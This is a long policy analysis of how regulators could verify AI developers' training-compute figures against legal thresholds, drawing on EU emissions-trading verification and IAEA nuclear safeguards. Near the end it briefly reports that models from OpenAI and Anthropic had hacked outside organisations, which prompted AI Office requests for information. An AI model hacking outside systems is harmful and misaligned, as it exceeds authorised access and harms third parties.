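A ledger covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. A developer could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by training for a year on about 800 H100s, which would draw little more than a megawatt. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for uses of thousands of chips over several months, so a run this slow could fall below that scale. A run at the American threshold would need about 8,000 chips for the same year and would be much easier to find.

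A developer could also hide a large run by splitting it up. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect this from what cloud companies can realistically observe. Their optimism seems reasonable when a developer rents openly from one company, but less so when the parts run in data centres with different owners, because each owner has only some of the evidence and somebody would have to combine it.

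To find undeclared chips, the verifier has to rely on the sales records and employee reports described earlier. Baker and colleagues add national intelligence, with satellite images and public information as weaker supplements. Most compute verifiers would have no satellites or spies, though other government agencies might help them.

No amount of this evidence can prove that there was no undeclared run. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares the problem with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The two numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. A legislature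 that asks a verifier to look for undeclared runs will have to make a similar judgement, including how large a run it is prepared to miss.

### Disclosures of how a company divides its compute

In November 2026, two proposals applied compute accounting to whole companies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the reports. His main purpose is to slow down the development of the most capable systems, and an agreement to do that is hard to enforce if companies can continue the restricted work on unmonitored chips.

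The AI Futures Project, where Lifland published the proposal, had earlier suggested that companies devote perhaps 70 per cent of their compute to customers and 25 per cent to transparent safety research. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposes giving auditors access much like a privileged employee's. It adds that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties.

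*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the record-keeping in more detail. A company would keep a database that accounts for all the chip-hours it uses. Each entry would give the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. An entry for a research job would also include the job's code and datasets, and links to any other jobs it started. An entry for serving customers would give the model, the number of tokens and whether the results were used in training. It would also include a transcript, unless the company had agreed not to keep the customer's data.

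The company would then convert its chips to a common unit, classify each job and estimate idle time. In one illustrative disclosure, research that improves AI capabilities takes 64 per cent of compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent. Another 2 per cent serves customers but also feeds back into training. Safety filters and other research take 4 per cent each, and the remaining 7 per cent is idle.

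According to Lifland, an auditor must verify that the compute it can see matches the claimed division and that there is no hidden compute elsewhere. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result regularly, for example every two weeks, along with the auditor's unresolved discrepancies and an estimate of the error rate. The company would also publicly describe perhaps 30 randomly selected projects from outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. A company that had labelled a big capabilities project as something else would therefore run a fair risk of having to describe it in public.

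Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under great pressure to cheat. Two of the evasions that worry them most are using outside compute that doesn't appear in the ledger and labelling capabilities research as something else. They argue that adding stronger auditing measures to the basic method would limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant pressure. This figure is a forecast for a system they propose, and they have no record of actual audits to support it.

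These proposals are designed to verify how a company divides its compute, not to certify one model's total. An audit could easily be accurate enough to enforce a limit on research and still miss an entire model. A company running 100,000 H100s for a year at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the 6 per cent is a share of all the company's compute, the error would be about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or more than seven training runs at the EU's higher threshold. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent in a single model's figure, but for a model at that threshold this is only 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

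The categories don't match either, since the disclosure counts abandoned experiments as capabilities research but the Commission leaves them out of a model's training compute. Dean and Larsen's proposed log doesn't require entries for research jobs to name the model. If companies added the model's name and recorded which earlier weights each job used, a verifier could collect all the jobs behind one model and apply the counting rule to them. Companies would have to keep such a log anyway to produce their disclosures, so this might be the cheapest way to get good evidence about individual models.

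A figure of this kind can already appear in an ordinary financial document. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, went on training, research and internal use. These dollar amounts can't be converted directly into operations, because the price of an hour of compute varies with the chip and the contract. But Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to move into financial reporting because misstatements there carry liability, and the filing shows that at least part of the breakdown of compute by use can be reported that way.

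### Whether totals are worth verifying

Several researchers doubt that a compute total is worth so much trouble. Cankaya expects that verifying a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and use, would not be enough to prevent covert AI development. He is thinking of an agreement under which governments would, for example, approve each model before use and ban certain uses. A compute total provides almost no evidence about whether someone has followed such rules. He would therefore capture enough evidence to identify every piece of work, and let the verifier decide later what to look for.

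This is a strong objection to relying on totals in a treaty of that kind, but a weaker one to relying on them in a threshold law, where the total determines whether the duties apply. A regulator checking whether a model used more than 10^25 FLOP doesn't need to know what each customer asked it. Baker and colleagues make a related but broader point that even a perfectly verified limit on operations may not reduce the risk it was meant to address. That point, like Hooker's objections to compute thresholds, is a matter for legislators.

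Cankaya's alternative would also need far more intrusive evidence, which he tries to protect with sealed computers and strict limits on what leaves them. War on the Rocks warns that any added assurance may expose something valuable, while protecting secrets leaves more uncertainty. A verifier that needs only a coarse total can mostly avoid this trade-off, because evidence such as a cloud company's bill reveals little about the model.

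## Grounds for objection and the size of error that matters

Even an honest developer's attestation will rarely match outside evidence exactly. A verifier therefore needs rules on which mismatches justify an objection, meaning a formal, reasoned refusal to accept the attestation as it stands. No AI law sets such rules for training compute. The EU has detailed rules for greenhouse gas emissions, and most of them would transfer well, though those on how large an error must be to justify an objection would need more adapting.

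### Seven grounds

A verifier that can check substance as well as form could object on any of seven grounds.

| Ground | What the verifier has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Which required item is absent | The attestation doesn't state utilisation |
| Wrong arithmetic | A different result from the developer's own inputs | A slipped power of ten |
| Misapplied counting rule | The rule's wording, what the developer did, and the effect on the total | The developer left out discarded synthetic data |
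| Unsupported assumption | That the total depends on an input with no record behind it | The developer assumed its utilisation instead of measuring it |
| Contradiction by outside evidence | A gap too large for the evidence's own uncertainty to explain | A cloud bill shows three times the reported chip-hours |
| Refusal of access | A specific, lawful request and the developer's failure to meet it | The developer won't hand over its job logs |
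| Suspected omission of a run | Something that links missing computation to this model | An engineer recalls that the final run reused an abandoned run's weights |

Missing information and wrong arithmetic are visible in the attestation itself, but the other grounds take more work. For a misapplied counting rule, the verifier has to calculate what the mistake changes. The mixture-of-experts project described earlier came to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's rule, including the computation used to generate 5 trillion synthetic tokens. If the developer had counted only the computation for the 1 trillion tokens it kept, it would have reported 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The verifier could easily prove this mistake and should have it corrected, but both figures are below the EU's higher threshold, so the developer's duties would stay the same.

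A verifier that objects on the basis of outside evidence has to allow for the weaknesses of that evidence. An electricity-based estimate that could be 50 per cent too high doesn't contradict an attestation that is 20 per cent lower. The verifier also needs a reason specific to the case to suspect an omitted run. If it suspects that the developer trained a separate, undeclared model, it should pass its evidence to the regulator.

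### A wrong figure and an unconfirmed one

Suppose a cloud company confirms that a developer used 10 million H100 hours to train a model. The developer assumes 25 per cent utilisation and reports 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40 per cent, the total would be 1.42 × 10^25. The verifier can't say that the developer's assumption is wrong, because language models do sometimes train at 25 per cent utilisation. But the verifier can't confirm the figure either, because utilisation above about 28 per cent would put the model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It should object that the assumption is unsupported and ask for measurements of how fast the chips processed the training data.

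The verifier needs separate findings for figures that are wrong and figures it can't confirm. If it could object only to figures it had shown to be wrong, developers would benefit from keeping poor records, but treating every unconfirmed figure as false would mean accusing developers that had lost their logs by accident. Wrong arithmetic and misapplied rules show that a figure is wrong, and a strong contradiction by outside evidence usually does too. Missing information, unsupported assumptions and refusals of access show only that the verifier can't confirm the figure. When the verifier suspects that a developer left out a training run, it reports the figure as unconfirmed, then changes the finding to wrong if it finds records of the run.

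The EU's emissions trading system makes this distinction. Operators, the companies that run the power stations, factories or aircraft it covers, report their emissions each year and hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide. An independent verifier checks the report first. Its rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), often called the Accreditation and Verification Regulation. In the version that applied from January 2025 (the Commission amended it again that June), the verifier has to give one of four opinions:

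- The report is satisfactory.
- It contains material misstatements that the operator didn't correct.
- The scope of the verification was too limited for the verifier to gather enough evidence.
- The operator's departures from its monitoring rules leave too much unclear.

The second opinion means the report is wrong, while the third and fourth mean the verifier can't confirm it. A verifier may find the scope too limited if data are missing, the operator has withheld information, or the emissions monitoring plan is too vague or lacks official approval.

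Both findings have consequences. In an advisory opinion for the EU's Court of Justice in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG*, Wahl (2015) explained that an operator without a satisfactory report can't transfer allowances until it has one. Under a German law he quotes, the authority also estimated the emissions of any operator that failed to report properly. The operator could not challenge the estimate, but it could avoid one by filing a proper report during the penalty proceedings.

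A compute law would need something similar. Otherwise, developers would learn that they are less likely to be proved wrong if they report figures nobody can check. The regulator could, for example, treat the model as above the threshold until the developer supplied the missing evidence. How far the regulator could go would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

### How an emissions verifier handles errors

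An emissions verifier has to approach each report with "professional scepticism". It traces figures back to their source, compares them with external data and redoes calculations. If a number looks unusual, the operator has to explain it and support the explanation with further evidence.

The regulation distinguishes a misstatement from a non-conformity. A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the data, excluding permitted measurement uncertainty. A non-conformity is a departure from the operator's permit or its monitoring plan, which the authority approves in advance. An operator can depart from the plan and still report the right total, so the verifier has to work out whether the departure affected the data. Similarly, an AI developer might promise to read utilisation from the chips' counters and then estimate it by hand. That would be a reason to examine the figure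 more closely, but it wouldn't prove the figure wrong.

When the verifier finds a problem, it tells the operator, which must correct it. If the operator doesn't, the verifier asks what caused the errors and decides whether those that remain are material, meaning large enough to matter to those who rely on the report. The usual materiality level is 5 per cent of total reported emissions, or 2 per cent for the largest plants and for aircraft operators that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. The verifier compares the errors' total with this level. It can also treat a smaller error as material because of the error's nature or circumstances. An error of any size is material if it could affect how the authority treats the report.

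Verifiers normally also have to visit the site to inspect measuring devices and interview staff, and the operator must let them in. A verifier that can access all the data remotely may skip the visit in some simple cases, such as a smaller plant that burns only natural gas and measures it with an officially regulated meter. The authority usually has to agree to skipping the visit. The verifier must still visit when it checks an operator's emissions for the first time, after a significant change to the monitoring plan, and whenever it has not visited in the two previous years.

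A compute law could copy this quite closely. A developer that owned its data centre would have to be inspected, but one that rented all its chips from a single unconnected cloud company might not, because the cloud company's bill would serve much the same purpose as the gas meter.

### Three margins around the threshold

A flat materiality level would work badly for compute. If a developer reports 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, an error of 3 per cent could hide that the model is above the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If it reports 2 × 10^24, the true figure could be four times as high without changing its duties under that threshold. The emissions rule is a better test, because it treats an error as material if it could affect how the authority treats the report. Under that rule, when the reported figure is below 10^25, an understatement is material if the true figure is above 10^25.

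To apply this test, the verifier has to decide how large an error to consider possible. Three numbers could guide this decision, though each comes from a different context.

The smallest is the 30 per cent margin in the European Commission's guidelines, which applies to the reported estimate. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore be within the margin if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The margin doesn't raise the threshold, so a provider that knows its model used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP must still notify the Commission. The guidelines allow the margin because precise estimates are difficult to make, for example before training is complete. That reason is much weaker once training has ended.

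Erben and colleagues give a factor of 2 for the gap between the two estimation methods. They also compare 23 pairs of estimates for models whose developers disclosed the necessary details, and report a 1.4-fold difference, give or take 0.68. Honest estimates can evidently differ by more than the Commission's 30 per cent. Since a provider may use any method, it could calculate its compute both ways and report whichever figure is below the threshold.

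Erben and colleagues would instead have the provider make both estimates and take their harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to the lower number. If the estimates were 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10^25, but the harmonic mean would be 9.3 × 10^24, below the threshold. The emissions rules are stricter in a similar case, when one plant transfers carbon dioxide to another and both measure it. The plants use the ordinary average if measurement uncertainty can explain the difference. If it can't, the verifier checks that any adjustment was conservative and that the authority approved it. A compute verifier should also find out why two estimates differ before averaging them.

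The largest number, a factor of 10, comes from Erben and colleagues, who suggest that an implausible difference between the provider's two estimates, for example one above that factor, would be evidence of non-compliance. They don't propose that regulators ignore smaller gaps, and they mention that regulators could also ask for more detailed justification. But a verifier that objected only to differences above a factor of 10 would miss many errors. The table applies each number to the difference between the reported figure and the true one.

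| Margin | Reports above this figure could hide a model over 10^25 | Highest true figure consistent with a report of 9 × 10^24 | Would it expose 3 × 10^25 reported as 9 × 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Factor of 2 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Factor of 10 | 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 | No |

The last column assumes that the verifier knows the true figure. Even then, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP reported as 9 × 10^24 wouldn't reach a tenfold trigger, because the true figure is only 3.3 times the reported one. With that trigger, a developer could report a figure just below the EU's threshold for a run that almost reached California's.

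### Missed violations and unfounded objections

The verifier has only an estimate of the true figure, so with a lower trigger it catches more false reports but also questions more honest ones. Suppose its independent estimate is within a factor of 2 of the truth 95 per cent of the time and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the results are roughly as follows.

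| Verifier acts if its estimate exceeds the report by more than | Accurate reports questioned | Caught if the true figure is 1.3 times the report | Caught if the true figure is 3.3 times the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 23% | 50% | Over 99% |
| A factor of 2 | 2.5% | 11% | 93% |
| A factor of 10 | Almost none | Almost none | 0.1% |

If twenty developers report figures just below the threshold and one of them has understated its compute by a factor of 3.3, a verifier using the 30 per cent trigger would almost certainly question the dishonest developer, along with about four honest ones. Fewer than one in five of the developers it questioned would be dishonest. With a trigger at a factor of 2, about two in three would be, but the verifier would have a 7 per cent chance of missing the dishonest developer.

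Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to the developers it questions. Answering a request for records might take a few days of staff time, while a formal objection could delay a product launch and damage the company's reputation. If the verifier misses a violation, a model goes on sale without the evaluations and security measures the law requires. It therefore makes sense to ask questions at a low trigger and object only when the evidence is stronger. But the table shows that even the lowest trigger catches only half the cases when the true figure is 1.3 times the report, so the verifier needs better measurements close to the threshold.

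### What to do about reports close to the threshold

Legislators could require more precision near the threshold. With a 10 per cent margin, only reports above 9.1 × 10^24 would remain in doubt, instead of those above 7.7 × 10^24. Forecasts would often fail this standard, but a final attestation could reasonably meet it. Some margin would still be necessary. Erben and colleagues stress that both methods are approximate, since chip software and other technical factors affect the count. A developer could also meet a stricter margin with invented inputs.

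Another option is to compare the top of the developer's range with the threshold. A developer that reported 8 × 10^24 with a 30 per cent margin would count as above the threshold, while one that had measured the same figure to within 10 per cent would not. This would reward good record-keeping and count a developer's uncertainty against it. The emissions rules take a similar approach to missing data. If an operator's method for filling a gap isn't approved in time, the verifier must check that the method doesn't underestimate emissions. Erben and colleagues also accept some overestimation. If a chip performs several jobs at different precisions that can't be separated, they recommend using the peak speed for the lowest precision.

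The drawback is that some models actually below the threshold would be subject to its duties. The AI Act's presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission probably couldn't make this change through guidelines alone. But it could use the top of the range to decide which reports to check.

A duty to explain would be less burdensome and fairer. It would apply whenever reasonable outside evidence put the figure on the other side of the threshold from the reported one, however small the gap. The developer in the example with 10 million chip-hours would have to produce its utilisation measurements. An honest developer could usually do so quickly. If a developer had no records, the verifier would issue a finding that it couldn't confirm the figure. As in emissions trading, the explanation would need supporting evidence, because otherwise a dishonest developer could invent a plausible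 one.

Automatic inspection is the most demanding remedy. If every report between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP triggered an inspection, the verifier wouldn't have to justify singling out a company. But developers would know the range and could report a figure below it. To avoid inspection, the developer in the first example would have to report about 2,400 of its 12,000 chips instead of 4,000. It would then be reporting a fifth of its chips instead of a third, which would be easier to disprove with cloud bills or electricity readings.

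The best arrangement is probably a stricter margin for final attestations and a duty to explain, followed by an inspection if the explanation is inadequate. Inspecting every developer in the range would make sense only if there were few of them.

### When an error comes to light after verification

A verifier may approve a figure that later turns out to be too low, as happened in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015). Nordzucker, a German sugar company, reported that a steam generator at one of its refineries had emitted 40,288 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2005. It left out 2,673 tonnes from steam used to dry beet pulp for animal feed. Germany's environment ministry had told the sugar industry in a letter that drying facilities were outside the emissions trading system. A verifier approved the report, and Nordzucker handed in allowances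 for the reported amount on time.

The German emissions authority later decided that the steam for drying did count. Nordzucker corrected its report and handed in the missing allowances in April 2007, but the authority still fined it €106,920, or €40 for each missing tonne. The omission was 6.6 per cent of the reported total, which would exceed today's materiality level for a plant of that size. The dispute was mainly about what the company had to count, rather than how much fuel it had burned.

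The EU Court of Justice ruled against fining Nordzucker, according to vLex's *EU Court Of Justice Rules On Consequences For Operators Who Understate Emissions*. EU law automatically penalized companies that handed in too few emissions allowances by the deadline, but not if the authority discovered only afterwards that a verified report was too low. Nordzucker had handed in exactly the number of allowances its verified report called for. The judges noted that verification was an essential condition for handing in allowances, and that authorities were supposed to use the verified total to check whether a company had handed in enough.

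Wahl argued that authorities could still check reports after a verifier had approved them and ask for more allowances, and that member states could set their own penalties for misreporting. This approach would suit compute. A developer that followed a reasonable reading of the counting rule and disclosed what it left out should not be fined if the regulator later reads the rule differently, but it should still have to correct the figure and take on any duties that follow. A developer that deceived the verifier should get no protection from the verifier's approval.

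A regulator could also prevent some of these disputes by approving a counting plan before training starts. Emissions verifiers work from such a plan, though they must still report any part of it that breaks the rules. Without one, compute verifiers would have only general guidelines and the developer's chosen method.

### How far emissions resemble compute

Companies calculate emissions and training compute in much the same way. A power station multiplies the fuel it burns by an emissions factor, and a developer multiplies its chip-hours by the chips' speed and utilisation. Both often buy the main input from an outside supplier that keeps its own records, and both can gain from underreporting.

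Understating emissions, however, brings a different kind of gain from understating compute. An operator pays for every tonne it emits, so a 5 per cent understatement saves it roughly 5 per cent of the cost whether its emissions are high or low. A developer gains almost nothing from understating its compute unless the lower figure falls below a threshold, in which case it avoids all the duties at once. Emissions reports also come every year, usually from the same plant, so the verifier can ask why this year's figure is lower than last year's. That comparison is less useful for large training runs, because each is to some extent new and a developer's next model may use ten times as much compute as its last.

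Mistakes are also harder to correct. Nordzucker made up its shortfall by handing in 2,673 allowances about a year late. A developer that learns a year after release that its model was above the threshold can still evaluate it, but people will already have used it for a year without the required safeguards. When a report is close to the threshold, the need to settle the figure before release therefore justifies asking some honest developers unnecessary questions.

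## Powers of access, burden of proof and appeal

The verifier needs some right to obtain evidence for each of the seven grounds for objection. It can prove a power-of-ten error from the attestation alone, but to prove that a developer left out 8,000 chips, it may need access to a supplier's bills, the developer's staff or the data centre. The table matches each ground to the powers it requires and compares these with the powers of the European Commission, the only regulator that receives compute figures without having to request them.

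| Ground | Power the verifier needs | The Commission's power over a model's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information or wrong arithmetic | Demand a corrected attestation | Yes |
| Misapplied counting rule | Demand job logs and saved weights, and question the engineers who know what each run was for | Documents and weights, but no formal interviews |
| Unsupported assumption | Demand the original measurements, or take new ones on the machines | Documents, but no clear right to measure a training cluster |
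| Contradiction by outside evidence | Obtain records from cloud companies, electricity suppliers and chip sellers | Only if the provider or the supplier cooperates |
| Suspected omission of a run | All of the above, and entry to the data centre | No express right of entry |
| Refusal of access | Impose a provisional result | Fines, and interim measures in urgent cases |

When evidence is missing, the verifier can impose a provisional result, such as treating the model as above the threshold, until the developer supplies it. Without this power, a developer with damaging records may be better off withholding them and paying a fine.

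### How the Commission can reclassify a model

Article 52 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lets a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The argument has to be about what the model can do. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider bears the burden of producing evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that manifestly calls into question the presumption created by passing the threshold. It can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it first sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond, and the provider's duties for models with systemic risk apply throughout the process.

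The Act has no similar procedure for a provider that says its model is below the threshold, because that provider doesn't notify anyone. If the Commission disbelieves the provider, one way to bring the model under the stricter rules is to decide that the model met the condition and that the provider failed to notify. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can also fine the provider for not notifying. But the Commission would first have to establish the compute figure.

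The other way is to designate the model using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include its size, number of users and training compute. Under the annex, the Commission can infer compute from the cost, duration or energy use of training, so it can act on rougher evidence. But the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. In the case of the developer that reported 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^25, the Commission could perhaps use electricity data to designate the model first and investigate the missing notification afterwards.

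Outside experts can start this process. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Act's scientific panel may alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. This would cover a suspicion that the provider had understated the model's compute. The panel must give facts and reasons, and its procedural rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority, so a member who noticed a model performing suspiciously well for its declared compute would have to persuade colleagues before an alert went out. The Commission can also act without an alert.

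### What it can demand from a provider

The Commission can ask a provider for its technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This power is broad enough to cover chip-hours, job logs and the provider's cloud bills. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

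The Commission's power to request information applies only to the provider, so it can't make a cloud company, electricity supplier or chip maker hand over records about a customer. Those companies may volunteer records, but otherwise the evidence comes through the company being checked, which can leave some of it out. This is probably the most important gap in the EU's powers for checking compute, and the easiest to close, since legislators would only have to extend the same kind of request to suppliers.

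The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the provider's information is insufficient. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, the Commission may request the model's source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators looked at. This is a useful precaution, since PIP's managers deceived TÜV for years partly because they knew what the auditors would see.

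Evaluators with access to a model's weights could count its parameters exactly, which would give them one of the two inputs to the architecture-based estimate of training compute. They couldn't tell from the weights how many tokens the developer used or how long the chips ran. They would need the training logs for that, and it is debatable whether a power to evaluate a model extends to the machines that trained it.

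### Whether the Commission can enter a data centre

The Commission has no express power to enter a data centre to check a model's training compute. Neither the articles on general-purpose models nor the implementing regulation mentions entering premises. The regulation allows access to hosting infrastructure, but this most naturally means a technical connection to the machines that run the finished model. The provider may have trained the model elsewhere.

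Elsewhere in the Act, Article 75a, added in 2026, lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if someone obstructs them (*Article 75a*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the law). The officials must apply for court authorisation where national law requires it. The article covers AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, but not the underlying models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office supervises systems built by the same company or corporate group as the model inside them.

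Most large developers sell a chatbot built on their own model, so the Commission might inspect a developer as the maker of its chatbot and come across records of the model's training. Article 75a allows the Commission to use what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act, which might include enforcing the duties on models. However, officials have to tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and a court might object if they used the chatbot as a pretext.

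The article also covers only premises in the EU that belong to the company concerned. Most data centres are outside Europe, and a building that the developer rents from a cloud company may not count as its own premises. An honest developer might invite inspectors in to end a dispute quickly. To enter a data centre in Texas without the owner's consent, the EU would need help from the American authorities.

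### Penalties and the first requests for information

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists the grounds, which include intentionally or negligently refusing access to a model or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider can therefore be fined just for giving a false compute figure in reply to a request. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. If staying below the threshold saved it €10 million and it expected the maximum fine, lying would make financial sense only if it thought the chance of discovery was below about one in thirty.

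Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may also request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, which would include correcting a false figure, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal to produce chip records would rarely meet that test by itself, so interim measures don't give a compute verifier the kind of provisional result it needs.

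These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission had already held informal compliance talks with providers for a year and still regards such talks as its "first tool of choice". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already described the requests by 26 August, so the earlier date is more likely.

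One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring of how people use them. The other, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. According to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models had hacked outside organisations, because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. None of these accounts mentions a disputed compute figure.

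Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled the documents "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91 has no such exception for models, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, so a provider that ignored one because of its title would take a considerable risk.

The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel, and it is building test environments where it can examine advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The test environments will help it judge what a model can do, but the whistleblower tool is likely to be more useful for checking compute reports, because the Commission can't compel interviews with a model developer's staff.

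### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The act doesn't assign any agency to check compute. The attorney general could use general powers to subpoena documents and testimony, including from third parties such as cloud companies, to investigate whether the act covers a developer. These powers allow the attorney general to obtain evidence that the Commission can't.

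The act doesn't require developers to report a compute figure, so a false one isn't punishable as such. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how developers manage it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that told journalists its model had used 8 × 10^25 operations when the real figure was 2 × 10^26 would not obviously be making a statement about catastrophic risk. It could still be penalised for failing to publish the documents required of a covered developer, but the state would have to prove the true figure in court. These penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company that passed 10^26 operations and didn't disclose it would be breaking the act without facing a penalty under it.

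The size of the penalty is also a problem. If staying outside the act saves a developer $10 million, as in the earlier example, a single $1 million fine won't deter it even if discovery is certain. But each missing document could count as a separate violation, and a large company would also worry about its reputation. Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, which seems especially true here.

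New York's attorney general can sue large developers that fail to file required reports or that make false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. If that office added training compute to the disclosure statement, a false figure would presumably become a false statement in a required filing. The attorney general would then have to prove only that the figure was false, even if the true figure was below the threshold. At present, New York is in much the same position as California.

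### Nuclear inspectors and North Korea's declaration

Governments have more experience of disputing declarations in nuclear safeguards, the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has to declare all its nuclear material, and the agency verifies the declaration. For many years inspectors mainly checked that the declared material was where it should be. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The agency's governing board has since confirmed that inspectors should verify that declarations are both correct and complete. By the same standard, a developer's compute report would be incorrect if it understated a training run and incomplete if it left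 one out.

In its first declaration, submitted in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste. As plutonium ages, part of it turns into americium, so a laboratory can date its separation. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and the plutonium didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from separating it. There was probably more plutonium somewhere, but the samples couldn't show how much.

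American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared sites that might hold the missing waste. In February 1993, after months of inconclusive talks, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. The agency may request one if it can't do its job with the information a country provides. North Korea replied that the sites were military and refused. In March it announced that it would leave the treaty, and in April the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The following year North Korean engineers unloaded the fuel from the country's reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence inspectors needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. The agency never established how much plutonium the country had made.

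The safeguards agreement handled the burden of proof well. The board could report North Korea without showing that it had diverted plutonium, as long as it found that the agency couldn't verify that none had been diverted. This is close to the finding of an unconfirmed figure described earlier. Enforcement failed because nobody was prepared to make North Korea comply, and the evidence then disappeared. South Africa, which had built and dismantled six bombs before joining the treaty, cooperated. It let inspectors go wherever they wanted and reconstruct years of production from its plants' operating records, and the agency was eventually satisfied that its declaration was complete.

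In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Countries that sign it must report on more activities, including uranium mining, related research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours', and can take environmental samples. To protect commercial and military secrets, a country may restrict what inspectors see, for example by covering equipment, provided the inspectors can still answer their question. The protocol must be in force in a country before the agency will vouch that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. For other countries with full safeguards, the agency vouches only for the declared material.

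Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to AI. Mauricio Baker, who led the working paper on six layers of evidence, argued in 2023 that preparation could make verifying AI agreements no harder than what governments had managed in nuclear arms control. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, questioned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that year whether the IAEA is the best model for regulating AI.

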